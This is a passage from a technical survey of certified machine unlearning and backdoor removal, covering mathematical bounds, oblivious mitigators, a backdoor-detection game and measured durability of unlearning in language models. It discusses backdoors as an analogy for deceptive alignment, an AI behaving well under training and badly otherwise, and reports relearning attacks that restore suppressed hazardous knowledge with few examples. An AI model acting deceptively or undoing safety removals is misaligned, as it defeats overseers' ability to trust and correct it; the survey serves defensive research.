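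The simplest repair adds enough Gaussian noise to hide the distance between the starting model and its target, then trains on the retain set. The standard deviation of the noise is κ times that distance, where κ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε is larger when the privacy requirement is stricter. With δ = 0.00001, κ = 1 corresponds to an ε of about 4.8. For a model with d weights, the noise multiplies the distance to the target by about √(1 + dκ²), which is about ten when d = 100 and κ = 1.

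Accuracy here means *excess risk*, the amount by which the average loss on the retain set exceeds the lowest possible. Let s be the excess risk the developer will accept, divided by the largest excess risk an untrained model can have. Retraining then must sample about 1/s records. Van Waerebeke and colleagues prove the following, up to constants.

| Regime | When it applies | Repair time divided by retraining time |
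|---|---|---|
| Trivial | s ≥ w(w + κ√d) | 0, because adding noise is enough |
| Efficient | s well above w²(1 + dκ²) | at most about w²(1 + dκ²)/s |
| Inefficient | s below about w²(1 + κ²) | at least some positive constant |

Suppose the bank forgets 1% of the data, its model has 100 weights, κ = 1 and every constant is 1. Adding noise is then enough on its own if the bank accepts about 10% of the initial excess risk. At 5%, the ratio of repair time to retraining time is about 0.2. At 1%, the bound on that ratio reaches 1 and shows no saving.

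The saving shrinks because the bound on repair time grows with 1/s², while retraining time grows with 1/s. Stronger privacy requirements also reduce it quickly. With ε = 1 and the same δ, κ is about 4.8, and the bound shows a saving only if the bank accepts more than 24% of the initial excess risk.

The constants are not actually 1. The proof for the trivial regime replaces L²/µ with the initial excess risk, which is one-eighth as large. Including that factor raises the level at which noise alone would suffice from 10% to about 81% of the initial excess risk. The formulas are therefore more useful for showing what the ratio depends on than for predicting its value.

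A developer usually wants an excess risk of about one divided by the number of training records, since sampling error makes greater precision pointless. For a bank with 10 million records, a model with 40 weights and κ = 1, the bound then puts the computation needed to forget one record at about four millionths of that needed to retrain. This ratio grows with the square of the number of records to be forgotten and reaches 1 at about 500, so the bound shows no saving if the contractor prepared more records than that. For a network with more weights than training records, it shows no saving even for one record.

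### Why high precision removes the advantage

Van Waerebeke and colleagues use Le Cam's two-point method, a standard tool from statistics, to prove that no repair can do better in the inefficient regime. They construct two problems that give the repair the same information but have different answers.

Suppose each record has a value of +1 or −1, and the best model for a set of records is proportional to their average value. In the first problem, 50.5% of the retained records are +1. The forget set is 1% of the data, and nearly all its records are −1, so the overall average is zero. In the second problem, every value has the opposite sign. Training on all the data gives the same model, zero, in both problems.

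The starting model therefore contains no information about which problem the repair has to solve. Determining that requires sampling retained votes, and it takes on the order of 10,000 of them to distinguish 50.5% from 49.5%. With far fewer, the repair can't reliably get the excess risk below about 0.01% of its initial level. Retraining to that precision also takes on the order of 10,000 records, so beginning from the starting model saves at most a constant factor.

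A small forget set can hide only a small imbalance in this way. If the retained votes lean further to one side, the starting model leans with them and contains useful information, but the certificate limits how much the repair can use it. Swapping one forget set for another may change the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε − 1 + δ, and a short chain of such swaps connects the two problems. If ε is small, the repair must therefore behave almost identically in both, even though its starting models differ. This restriction gives rise to the κ² in the condition for the inefficient regime.

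There is a gap between the upper bound, which contains dκ², and the lower bound, which contains only κ². In the example with 100 weights, the proof that no large saving is possible applies below about 0.02% of the initial excess risk, while the simple repair stops saving time at about 1%. Nobody has shown whether a large saving is possible between those two levels. For a model with a billion weights, the gap could be a factor of nearly a billion, so the bounds leave the question almost entirely open for large models, even those with convex losses.

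Van Waerebeke and colleagues also measured the ratio on a small set of handwritten digits and on artificial data, forgetting 1% of the data each time. They found all three regimes. For the digits, they set the noise using the true distance between the full-data model and the retrained one. A developer could learn that distance only by retraining, so a real repair would need more noise.

### Forget data that is unlike the rest

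The bounds above allow losses with sharp corners. If the loss is also smooth, meaning its gradient changes gradually, each pass of gradient descent over the whole retain set shrinks the distance to the best model by a constant factor. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a repair that runs this descent from the old model and adds noise once at the end. The number of passes grows with the logarithm of the distance from the old model to the best one.

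Suppose the squared distance to the best model has to fall to 0.00001. Leaving out constants, retraining from a distance of 1 takes ln(100,000), or about 11.5 passes. Repairing a model that starts 0.01 away takes ln(1 + 10), or about 2.4 passes. Starting 100 times closer saves about four fifths of the passes. Starting 10 times closer takes about 6.9 passes and saves about two fifths.

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, also describe the speedup as logarithmic. They found and corrected a mistake in the earlier analysis of accuracy. The repaired model's excess risk is the ordinary sampling error plus a penalty of order r², the same as for retraining.

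They then asked whether any repair could be more accurate than retraining, given that the old model has seen more data. For the best possible repair, the penalty is about r² × e^(−2ε/(d+2)). With 100 weights and ε = 1, this is only 2% below the penalty for retraining. The improvement becomes large when ε is much greater than the number of weights, but a certificate with such a large ε guarantees little. Their own algorithm finds the best model for the retain set as one of its steps, so it doesn't save computation either.

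These results suit forget data that resembles the retain set, as when ordinary customers ask for their records to be deleted. Allouah and colleagues call this *in-distribution* unlearning. *Out-of-distribution* data can be completely different from the retain set, and a single such record can make the repair slower than retraining.

Suppose a model estimates the average of 1,000 numbers. The 999 retained numbers average 1, and the contractor entered the last number as 1,000,001. The full-data average is 1,001, which is 1,000 away from the correct answer of 1. By the same formula, repairing the model from there takes about 25 passes, compared with 11.5 for retraining from zero. Allouah and colleagues prove that one record can make the distance as large as the person who writes it likes. The earlier bound of wL/µ does not cover this case because it relies on the assumption that no record has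 a gradient longer than L, which fails for squared error when the numbers have no limit.

A developer who notices the problem can discard the old model and retrain, so the most the contractor can do is eliminate the saving from reusing it. But he may want to do that to make deletion too expensive to carry out.

Allouah and colleagues fix this by changing how the original model is trained. At each step, the training algorithm discards the largest and smallest gradient values for each weight and averages the rest. In the example, discarding one value at each end removes the 1,000,001, so the trained model ends up near 1 whatever number the contractor chose. The repair then starts close to its target. The computation it needs depends on the fraction of data forgotten and on how well the best model fits the retained records, but no longer on what the forget set contains.

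In a linear regression test with 1,000 examples, where the data to be forgotten had shifted labels, repair took up to ten times as long after ordinary training as after trimmed training.

The developer has to choose trimming before training and guess how many records might be bad. The proof works only if that guess is at most a third of the data, or less if the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. A bank that trained in the ordinary way and found out about its contractor afterwards would have to retrain to use this method. Trimming may also discard honest but unusual records, which a bank looking for rare kinds of fraud would want to keep.

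### How well a model predicts the removed records

The limit L describes the worst record anyone could have added. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, replace it with a quantity that depends on the actual forget set. For an ordinary squared penalty on the weights, they prove that

distance between the two models ≤ (r/µ) × π,

where µ is now the strength of the penalty. The quantity π is the length of the average gradient on the forget set, including the penalty's own gradient, at the *retrained* model. They interpret it as a prediction error. If a model that never saw the removed records would have predicted them well, removing them hardly moves the best model.

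The bank can't compute π at the retrained model without retraining. But Doikov and Koloskova bound the work of the repair using π at the model the bank already has. Measuring it there takes one pass over the forget set, so the bank could estimate how much work the repair would take before starting it.

Their repair is a second-order method. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss, whereas a second-order method also uses its curvature and can jump almost directly to the bottom of the bowl. For logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, the number of steps is about

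√(rπ/µ) + ln(rπ/(µ × tolerance)).

Suppose the bank forgets 1% of the data, µ = 0.001, the repaired model must be within 0.001 of the best one, and constants are 1. If π = 0.1, the repair takes about 8 steps. If the removed records are predicted a hundred times worse, it takes about 22 steps. The corresponding bound for gradient descent multiplies the logarithm by a factor that grows with the size of the data and with 1/µ, so the bound can be thousands of times larger.

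Each second-order step takes more computation, however, because it needs a table of curvatures with d² entries. That is 1,600 entries for the bank's 40 weights and 10¹⁸ for a billion weights. Doikov and Koloskova prove their fast rates only for linear models.

The bound is least helpful for the records a safety team most wants to remove. Records that plant a backdoor are designed to contradict the others, so a model trained without them would predict them badly and may be far from the model trained with them. Removing records that a clean model would have predicted anyway takes little computation, but it also changes little.

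### Which records the repair can read

Van Waerebeke and colleagues' lower bound depends on their restriction that the repair can't read the forget set. In the voting example, a repair that could read the forgotten votes would subtract them from the total and compute the retained average exactly, without sampling.

*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to least-squares regression. Because the gradients on the retain set and the forget set cancel at the trained model, the forget set alone gives the exact gradient on the retain set. The repair still needs the curvature to turn that gradient into a step of the right length, but a small random sample of the retain set, without labels, is enough to estimate the curvature.

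Xie and colleagues prove that no method with the same information can improve on the worst-case error by more than a constant factor. Retraining would have part of this error too. The rest grows with the share of data forgotten and with how much the forgotten records differ from the retained ones.

The method aims only to correct the bias that the forgotten records caused. It doesn't hide whether those records were ever used, so it doesn't give an (ε, δ) certificate. Correcting the bias may be enough for the bank if it only wants its predictions to stop reflecting the contractor's dishonesty, but a person with a legal right to have their data erased might reasonably want more.

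Some developers no longer have any of the retain set, perhaps because they deleted it for privacy or had no right to store it. As the threshold example in the previous section showed, the trained model and the forget set may then not be enough to determine the right answer. Radić and colleagues also calculated how much information about its training data a model must store for such a repair to work.

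The threshold learner stores only its lowest positive example. Suppose there are 1,000 training records and about a million possible positions, arranged so that the stored threshold contains 10 bits of information about the data. Different deletion requests leave different positive examples as the lowest, and the repair can return the correct new threshold only if the stored model already contains it. To handle requests to delete up to 100 records without error, the model must store at least 1,000 bits. If the repair may return the wrong threshold 10% of the time, the minimum is still about 850 bits.

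Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, is a more extreme case. Radić and colleagues construct datasets on which positive and negative labels cancel, so every fitted weight is zero and the model contains no information about which dataset produced it. With 8,000 records, exact deletion of single records still requires at least 1,585 bits of stored information. The fitted weights can't hold this information, so the developer would have to store it alongside the model.

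For learners like the two above, a developer who destroys the training data to protect privacy can honour later deletion requests only if the model, or something stored with it, still holds much of that data. The bound doesn't specify what developers must store or in what form. Large neural networks memorise some of their training data anyway, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether a repair could use this memorised data.

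## Removing hidden behaviour from any accurate model without finding it

The savings in the last section came from starting with a model whose weights were close to those of a retrained one. The bank can't count on that closeness if the contractor planted a backdoor, but it can check that the model answers almost all inputs correctly. For some kinds of task, this accuracy is enough for the bank to remove any backdoor with less data or less computation than training takes.

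Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore remove backdoors without looking for them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

### What a secure repair has to do

Goldwasser and colleagues treat a backdoor as any adversarial choice among the models that are accurate on average, so the repair has to work for whichever accurate model the contractor picks. The repair procedure, which they call a *mitigator*, can query the suspect model and draw trusted labelled samples. A *global* mitigator returns a whole new model, while a *local* mitigator takes one input and returns only the answer that a clean model would give.

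The definition of security uses a reference distribution of clean models, such as those that honest training would produce. Let η₀ be the error rate allowed in the suspect model and η₁ the error rate allowed after repair. A mitigator is secure for a family of data distributions if

- there is a negligible function µ such that,
- for every input dimension n and every data distribution D in the family,
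- there is a reference distribution G over models such that,
- for every security parameter s and every model f with error at most η₀ under D,
- the repaired model's distribution is within µ(s) of G, and its error exceeds η₁ with probability at most µ(s).

The security parameter s sets how much work the mitigator does to avoid failure. A negligible function, such as 2⁻ˢ, shrinks faster than one divided by any power of s. In the strictest version of the definition, "within µ(s)" means that the repaired model and a draw from G are (0, µ(s))-indistinguishable.

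The order of these conditions matters. G comes after D, so it can depend on the right answers, but before f, so the same G has to serve as the reference for every accurate model, with or without a backdoor. If f came first, G could be f itself, and a mitigator that returned every model unchanged would count as secure.

This guarantee is uniform over accurate starting models only. The reduction to training doesn't apply, because a model with random weights gets about half of all yes-or-no questions wrong. The dummy model in Gunn's argument isn't accurate enough either. Using a mitigator as a training method would first require an accurate model.

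The bank can check the model's accuracy by having a clerk review its answers on randomly drawn transfers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that about 1/η₀² labelled samples are enough to estimate the error rate. However, the bank usually has to assume that its data come from a distribution in the required family. The contractor may choose the model but must not be able to choose the real transfers or their correct answers.

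### Correcting a faulty calculator

The repairs rely on *random self-reducibility*, an idea from the 1980s. A task has this property if the answer to any particular question can be worked out from the answers to random ones.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a randomly scattered 15% of questions. To find 37 + 85, we pick a random number, say 20, and use the program to compute 37 + 20 = 57, then 85 − 20 = 65, and finally 57 + 65 = 22. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. If we repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, we almost always get the right answer without finding out which questions the program gets wrong.

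This version works because the errors are scattered. A contractor could instead make the program give a wrong answer whenever the first number is 37. Only 1% of additions would be wrong, but 37 + 20 would always be one of them.

Some tasks allow a version that works wherever the errors are. Suppose the program multiplies its input by 7, modulo 100, and the user can add and subtract. To find 7 × 37, the user picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 20, and asks for 7 × 57 and 7 × 20. The program returns 99 and 40, and the user subtracts to get 59. Because 20 was random, 57 was equally likely to be any number in that range. If the program is wrong on 15% of inputs, both answers are right at least 70% of the time, even if the contractor knew that someone would ask about 37. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the chance that most results are wrong is below one in 3,000.

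Randomised smoothing, a common defence, also queries the model many times, but on inputs close to the one of interest. The contractor can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers on all those nearby inputs, which hardly affects average accuracy. Self-correction spreads its queries over all inputs, and he can't corrupt the answers to many of those without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

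### Linear rules

Suppose a model predicts a number from n measurements, the inputs are uniform over a convex region such as a ball, and the correct answer is close to a linear function of the measurements. Adding a random shift no longer works, because the shifted input may fall outside the region. The local mitigator of Goldwasser and colleagues uses two points on a line instead. To get a clean answer at an input x*, it does the following.

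1. Draw a random point x from the region.
2. Follow the line from x* through x to the edge of the region, and pick a second point x′ on it. The probability density of x′ at distance r from x* is proportional to rⁿ⁻¹.
3. Query the model at x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*.
4. Repeat, skip pairs that are too close together, and take the median of the results.

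The density in step 2 makes x′ uniform over the region as well. (A uniform choice along the line would put too many points near x*, since most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface.) Each query is therefore a random input on its own, even though the pair depends on x*. If the model is badly wrong on at most 1% of inputs, most pairs give two good answers, and the others have little effect on the median.

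With s = 10, the algorithm makes 6,400 queries and fails with probability at most about 1 in 5,500, regardless of the number of measurements, n. It uses labelled samples only for the accuracy check, and their number doesn't depend on n either. Learning a linear rule from scratch takes on the order of n labelled samples.

The drawback is a loss of precision. When n = 100, half of the points x′ lie in the last 0.7% of the line, so x and x′ tend to be close together and far from x*. If their distances from x* are 0.99 and 0.97, the result is 49.5 times the answer at the nearer point minus 48.5 times the answer at the farther one. An error of 0.001 in each answer can then become an error of 0.098 in the result. To guarantee a result within a given tolerance, the proof requires the model's error to be at most 1/(20n) of that tolerance on 99% of inputs, and the true answers must be equally close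 to a linear rule. With 40 measurements and a tolerance of $100, the maximum allowed error is 12.5 cents.

The bank must also repeat the queries for every prediction. Leaving out constants, fitting a linear model to n samples takes n³ operations, and one repaired prediction takes 6,400n. For 40 measurements, retraining takes 64,000 operations and one repaired prediction takes 256,000, so the repair saves labels but not computation. For 10,000 measurements, the bank could make about 15,000 repaired predictions before they took more computation than retraining.

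The contractor can still decide exactly where the answer falls within the tolerance. A second algorithm uses trusted labelled samples to estimate and subtract this bias, so that the average prediction is right for any number of samples. In principle, about √n × ln n samples are enough to limit the error of single predictions too. But with the constants in the proof, the bound on the failure probability stays above 100% until there are more than 10¹⁷ samples.

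### Polynomials

For a polynomial of degree k, the mitigator picks k + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through the model's outputs at those points. The mitigator again needs no labelled samples, and the number of queries grows with k but not with n. Learning such a polynomial from scratch requires labelled samples, and the number needed grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k.

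The loss of precision is much worse than for linear rules. For a rule of degree k with n measurements, the proof requires the model to be more precise than the result by a factor of 4(80nk²)ᵏ. For a quadratic rule with 40 measurements, that factor is about 655 million. The rule has only 861 coefficients, so the bank would do better to collect a few thousand trusted labels and refit it.

Some of this loss is unavoidable if the repaired answer has to be close to the true one. For example, the true rule could be "always 0" or 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre of a ball of radius 1. If each input x has 10,000 measurements, the second rule gives a value below 0.01 on all but a fraction e⁻⁵⁰ of the ball, so a model that always answers 0 is accurate under either rule. The right answer at the centre is 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second, and querying this model can't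 reveal which rule is true.

The difficulty comes from using real numbers. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) is a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, one of the four people who devised these repairs. It describes the same method in arithmetic modulo a prime, where each answer is either right or wrong, so there are no small errors to magnify. For quadratic rules, this version recovers the exact answer from a model that is wrong on up to a ninth of its inputs.

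### Rules with a few large components

The global mitigator works on yes-or-no facts, coded as +1 and −1, when all combinations are equally likely. Any function of such facts is a weighted sum of products of them. If +1 stands for a warning sign and for "refuse", the bank's rule about three facts is

½ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

All four weights have size ½. Goldwasser and colleagues call a function τ-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least τ, so this rule is ½-heavy.

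The mitigator uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the products with large weights in the suspect model without checking all 2ⁿ products. It then keeps the list of these products, discards the model's weights, and estimates new ones from trusted labelled samples.

Suppose the bank's model takes forty facts, of which only these three matter. The proof holds if the model is wrong on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs, which here is one in 576, or about 1.9 billion of the 1.1 trillion possible inputs. Errors at that rate change each weight by at most 2/576, or about 0.0035. Wherever the contractor puts his errors, the four true weights stay near ½ and all the others stay near zero, so the list is the same. The repaired model depends on the suspect one only through this list, so it is almost independent of the backdoor.

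This repair is faster than any known way to learn the rule when the rule gives a yes-or-no answer and each of its products involves at most log₂ n facts. Every decision tree of depth log₂ n is a rule of this kind. The nonzero weights in such rules have size at least 2/n, and the repair takes time polynomial in n. The best known method of learning these rules from random samples takes time of about n^(log n), and computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰.

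However, the repair requires a suspect model that is wrong on at most one input in 36n², which is one in 36 million when n = 1,000. The number of labelled samples in the proof also grows roughly as n⁴, so the repair saves computation but not data. It is useful only if someone already has an extremely accurate model of a rule that is hard to learn. A contractor might have one if he knew the rule or could ask for the correct labels of inputs he chose.

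### Why the guarantee can't cover every distribution

All these repairs assume a particular distribution of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a mitigator that only queries the model needs such an assumption to be much faster than learning. Its advantage over training from scratch is that it can query the suspect model on inputs of its choice. They use a 2009 theorem by Feldman, which implies that these queries save at most a constant factor in time if the method has to work for every distribution.

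If the suspect model is perfectly correct, mitigation is the same as learning with help from someone who answers every question correctly. A learner who has only random labelled samples can imitate any distribution-free method for doing this.

1. Collect a sample whose size is about V divided by the square of the target error.
2. Run the method as if these were the only inputs in the world, all equally likely.
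3. When the method asks about an input in the sample, look up the label. When it asks about any other input, make up an answer and stick to it, since such inputs never occur in this pretend world.

The method works for every distribution, so it works for this one and returns a classifier with low error on the sample. The sample is large enough that the classifier also has low error on the real distribution. The learner has therefore done without questions, and has taken only as long as the method plus the time needed to handle the sample. A distribution-free mitigator can't be much faster than that learner. (The argument limits running time. It doesn't rule out a mitigator that uses fewer labels.)

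The imitation fails if the method has to work only when all 2⁴⁰ inputs are equally likely, because the method may then not work in a pretend world of only a few million inputs. When all inputs are equally likely, asking questions can help a lot. For example, cryptographers widely believe that it is infeasible to learn a parity rule (whether an odd number of some unknown set of facts are true) from noisy random samples, but it is easy to learn one by asking about chosen inputs.

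Fixing the distribution isn't enough either. Suppose that all N inputs are equally likely and the true rule could be any table of answers, like the 256 classifiers on eight inputs. A mitigator can then only guess the answers it hasn't seen. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the mitigator uses at most N/4 samples and at most N/4 queries, a learner without the model can do as well with about twice their combined number of labelled samples, which allows for repeats. Guesses are wrong half the time, so an error rate of 1% requires seeing 98% of the table.

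This lower bound uses only the requirement that the repaired model be accurate. Adding the security requirement gives a stronger conclusion, which follows from the definition. If two models differ in only one row of the table and both are accurate enough, the repair has to give nearly the same answer for that row from either of them, so the model's own answer there can't influence the result. When the rule has no structure, the other rows contain no information about that row's answer, so the mitigator must guess unless it has a trusted label for it. This applies to every row, so trusted labels have to cover nearly the whole table, and neither querying the model nor reading its weights can replace them.

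Linear, polynomial and Fourier-heavy rules avoid this because two rules from the same family that agree closely on almost all inputs can differ only by a limited amount on the rest. An accurate model therefore narrows down what the true rule can be on every input, including those the model gets wrong.

### Backdoors with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game for a class of models with VC dimension V. The attacker chooses the distribution but not the input that triggers the backdoor.

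1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction η of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a new random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

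The defender sees the full description of the model but has no trusted labels. If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could take two models that differ on one rare input and toss a coin to decide which to call the original. No defender could then do better than guess which model was the original.

With unlimited computing time, the best defender wins with probability between 1 − 15Vη and 1 − (V − 1)η/2, and guessing always wins half the time. When V = 1,000, the best defender wins at least 98.5% of the time if the backdoor changes one input in a million (η = 10⁻⁶), but at most 50.05% of the time if it changes one in a thousand (η = 10⁻³). Defence is therefore possible when η is well below 1/V.

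The defender wins by training new models on the suspect model's answers. When η is one in a million, the defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect model and trains a new model on them. At least 80% of the time, the sample contains no input whose answer the backdoor changed. The new model then usually predicts what the original model would have answered on the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect model.

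This reduces the need for trusted labels but not for computation. Where a fast learning method exists, the proof has the defender take 922 votes to win 99% of the time, training a new model for each vote. Fewer votes would probably be enough, but a defender with trusted labels would still do better to retrain once. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a variant that draws only one random model from the neighbourhood of the suspect one and compares the two models' answers. Its error bound is worse by only a logarithmic factor, but drawing the random model may be slow.

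The learning method behind the general result takes exponential time, which matters a great deal for some classes of models. If the models can be any polynomial-size Boolean circuits, then under cryptographic assumptions an attacker can change the answer to a single input out of 2ⁿ so that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because Vη is tiny.

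If a class has a fast learning method, it also has a fast defence, but the converse is false. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions in which any two functions differ on about half of all inputs. No fast method can learn this class. But because the functions differ so much, the attacker has no suitable f* to choose, so a defender who never raises the alarm wins.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one yes-or-no fact about the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor changes fewer than one input in 10 billion. The defender runs the tree once and flags the input if the path to the leaf checked 17 or more different facts, which means that fewer than one input in 100,000 reaches that leaf.

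False alarms are rare, because 1,000 leaves that each hold fewer than one input in 100,000 hold at most 1% of inputs between them. A real trigger usually sets off the alarm because the original and backdoored trees give different answers at the trigger, so they differ on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees. The fraction of inputs that do so is at least the product of the two leaves' shares. If the trigger's leaf in the original tree holds more than one input in 100,000, its leaf in the backdoored tree must hold fewer, or the trees would differ on too many inputs.

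This defence needs no samples and no extra queries, so it takes far less work than any learning method. But it works only if the backdoor is much rarer than the general result requires.

### Who chooses the input

The two sets of results make opposite assumptions about the attacker.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution and true rule | nature chooses, from a stated family | attacker chooses |
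| Input in question | attacker chooses | chance chooses |
| True labels | may be noisy | match some model in the class exactly |
| Trusted labelled samples | available | none |
| Access to the model | queries only | full description |
| What the defender produces | a clean answer | a verdict on whether the input is the trigger |

The bank's contractor presumably knows which transfers he wants approved, so the bank needs a guarantee that covers inputs he chooses. The game with a random trigger would apply to a contractor who has to get one ordinary transfer approved and then alters the model for it.

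Christiano and colleagues were concerned with a different attacker, the training process itself. They use backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of being in training and badly otherwise. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's post about the paper, gives a reason to expect η to be below the threshold in this case. The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. If the training set is about that large too, a difference on more than 1 in V inputs would probably show up during training, and training would then remove it.

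The post nevertheless expresses doubt that the voting strategy would help. It works because a random sample is likely to miss a random trigger, whereas a deceptive system's trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning. Training new models could also produce the same deception again. Christiano and his co-authors are more hopeful about defences based on how the model arrives at its answer, like the one for decision trees. They have few examples of such defences, though, and a simple version fails for Boolean formulas. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor in which every gate receives only common patterns of inputs, even at the trigger.

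### Work since 2024

A local mitigator makes new random choices for every input, so it can give slightly different answers to the same question. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) shows how to avoid this in a related problem, protecting a classifier against small input changes that flip its answer. The method starts with a classifier that resists such changes at almost all inputs and adds a local correction procedure whose random choices are fixed in advance. With high probability, the same choices work for every input, so the result is a single classifier with fixed answers.

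*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers attackers who can only tamper with training data, as a contractor who prepares records might. Suppose the rule that decides which inputs are triggers belongs to a class with VC dimension V. Under the paper's assumptions, a defender can then reconstruct this rule in polynomial time, using about as many labelled examples as it takes to learn any other rule of that complexity. The examples have to be labelled by whether they set off the backdoor, and a bank that doesn't know what the backdoor does would struggle to get such labels.

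Neither result extends secure mitigation to the data that large models handle. Alam and Saalmann list questions still open in April 2026, including what mathematical structure mitigation needs and whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. To use this kind of repair on a chatbot, someone would have to find a way to work out the right response to any given prompt from the chatbot's responses to random prompts.

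## What repairing large language models has cost in practice

No proof has yet produced a useful guarantee for a large language model. Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge or bad behaviour use methods that come with no guarantee, then test the result. Many of these tests measure *durability*, or how much further training it takes to bring back what the repair removed. Durability matters most when anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer can't stop people from training it further. So far, repairs that use a tiny fraction of the original training computation have been easy to undo, and the most durable repairs have used most or all of that amount.

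### Matching a clean model's answers is not enough

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), half English and half Korean. They also trained a clean model of the same size on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions in both languages matched the clean model's almost perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean, the fine-tuned one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the clean model in the same way, took about as long to learn Korean as the clean model did. The results were similar for models with 300 million parameters that had to forget multiplication and division.

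An (ε, δ) certificate that compares repaired models with clean ones would rule out much faster relearning, because it still holds after both get the same further training. If 1% of clean models learn good Korean within 500 steps, then with ε = 1 and a very small δ, at most about 2.7% of repaired models could do so. If repaired models regularly relearn faster than clean ones learn, the repair can't have a tight certificate, however similar the models' answers are. Passing every test so far doesn't show that a repair has a tight certificate, because it may fail the next one.

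Durability tests can't confirm or refute the proof that a universal repair takes as many resources as training, because none of the methods below guarantees the same result from every starting model. The measurements show how much has been enough with current methods, but a durable repair that needs far less might still exist.

### Suppression by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes by far the fewest resources. Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean in 100 small steps, roughly a thousandth of the original training or less, and needed labels for under 0.01% of the training data. The model became about as bad at predicting Korean as if it were guessing, while its English hardly changed. Training on Korean quickly reversed the suppression.

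Larger models have the same weakness. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes tests of a model with 7 billion parameters on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. After a standard suppression method, the model answered about 26% of the biology questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but training on 60 examples brought it back to 63%. An extra training objective, designed to slow relearning, kept the figure to 36%.

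*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports improvements on the same benchmark from a method that also targets minor components of the model's internal representations. Such results need outside testing. According to *TamperBench* (2026), papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of further training, but outside testers have found resistance to only several hundred.

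*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that how far a repair moves the weights is a poor guide to how long the repair will last, since random damage also moves the weights. It matters more whether the repair changes the weights that the unwanted knowledge depends on and spares the others. This doesn't contradict the bounds for nearby starting models, which depend on the distance to the retrained model, not on how far the repair has moved from the old one.

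### Distillation into a damaged copy

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of another (the teacher). If the teacher is a suppressed model and the student starts from random weights, the student learns the abilities that appear in the teacher's predictions but not the suppressed ones. This is much more durable than suppression alone, but it requires training a new model.

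To reduce the work, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

student's weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random weights.

With α = 0 the student is identical to the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. In most experiments β was 0.1, so at α = 0.6 the student kept 40% of each weight and had a little noise added. Training then continued until the student recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to be kept, or had gone through the pretraining data once.

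Higher values of α made the repairs more durable but took more computation. At α = 0.6, the student needed about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. At the strongest settings, the student was as durable as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and Lee and colleagues reported that it took 60–80% as much computation.

The saving in computation is probably smaller than the saving in training steps, because each distillation step also has to run the teacher. If a gradient step takes as much computation as three queries, running the teacher adds a third. With batches of equal size, 60–80% of the steps is then about 80–107% of the computation. Distillation has a clearer advantage in labelling, since filtering requires a decision about every document in the training data.

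Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and it worked less well. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% as many as the 2 trillion Google had used to train the model. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 55% to 49% at α = 0.25 and to 25%, the same as guessing, at α = 0.6. The version with α = 0.25 resisted relearning better than suppression alone, but other methods offered a similar trade-off between durability and general ability.

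They blame the small amount of distillation data. If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining data at α = 0.6 as the small models did, distillation would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used. A company that already distils its large models into cheaper ones would pay little extra, because the only added step would be suppressing the unwanted knowledge before distillation.

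### Training again on filtered data

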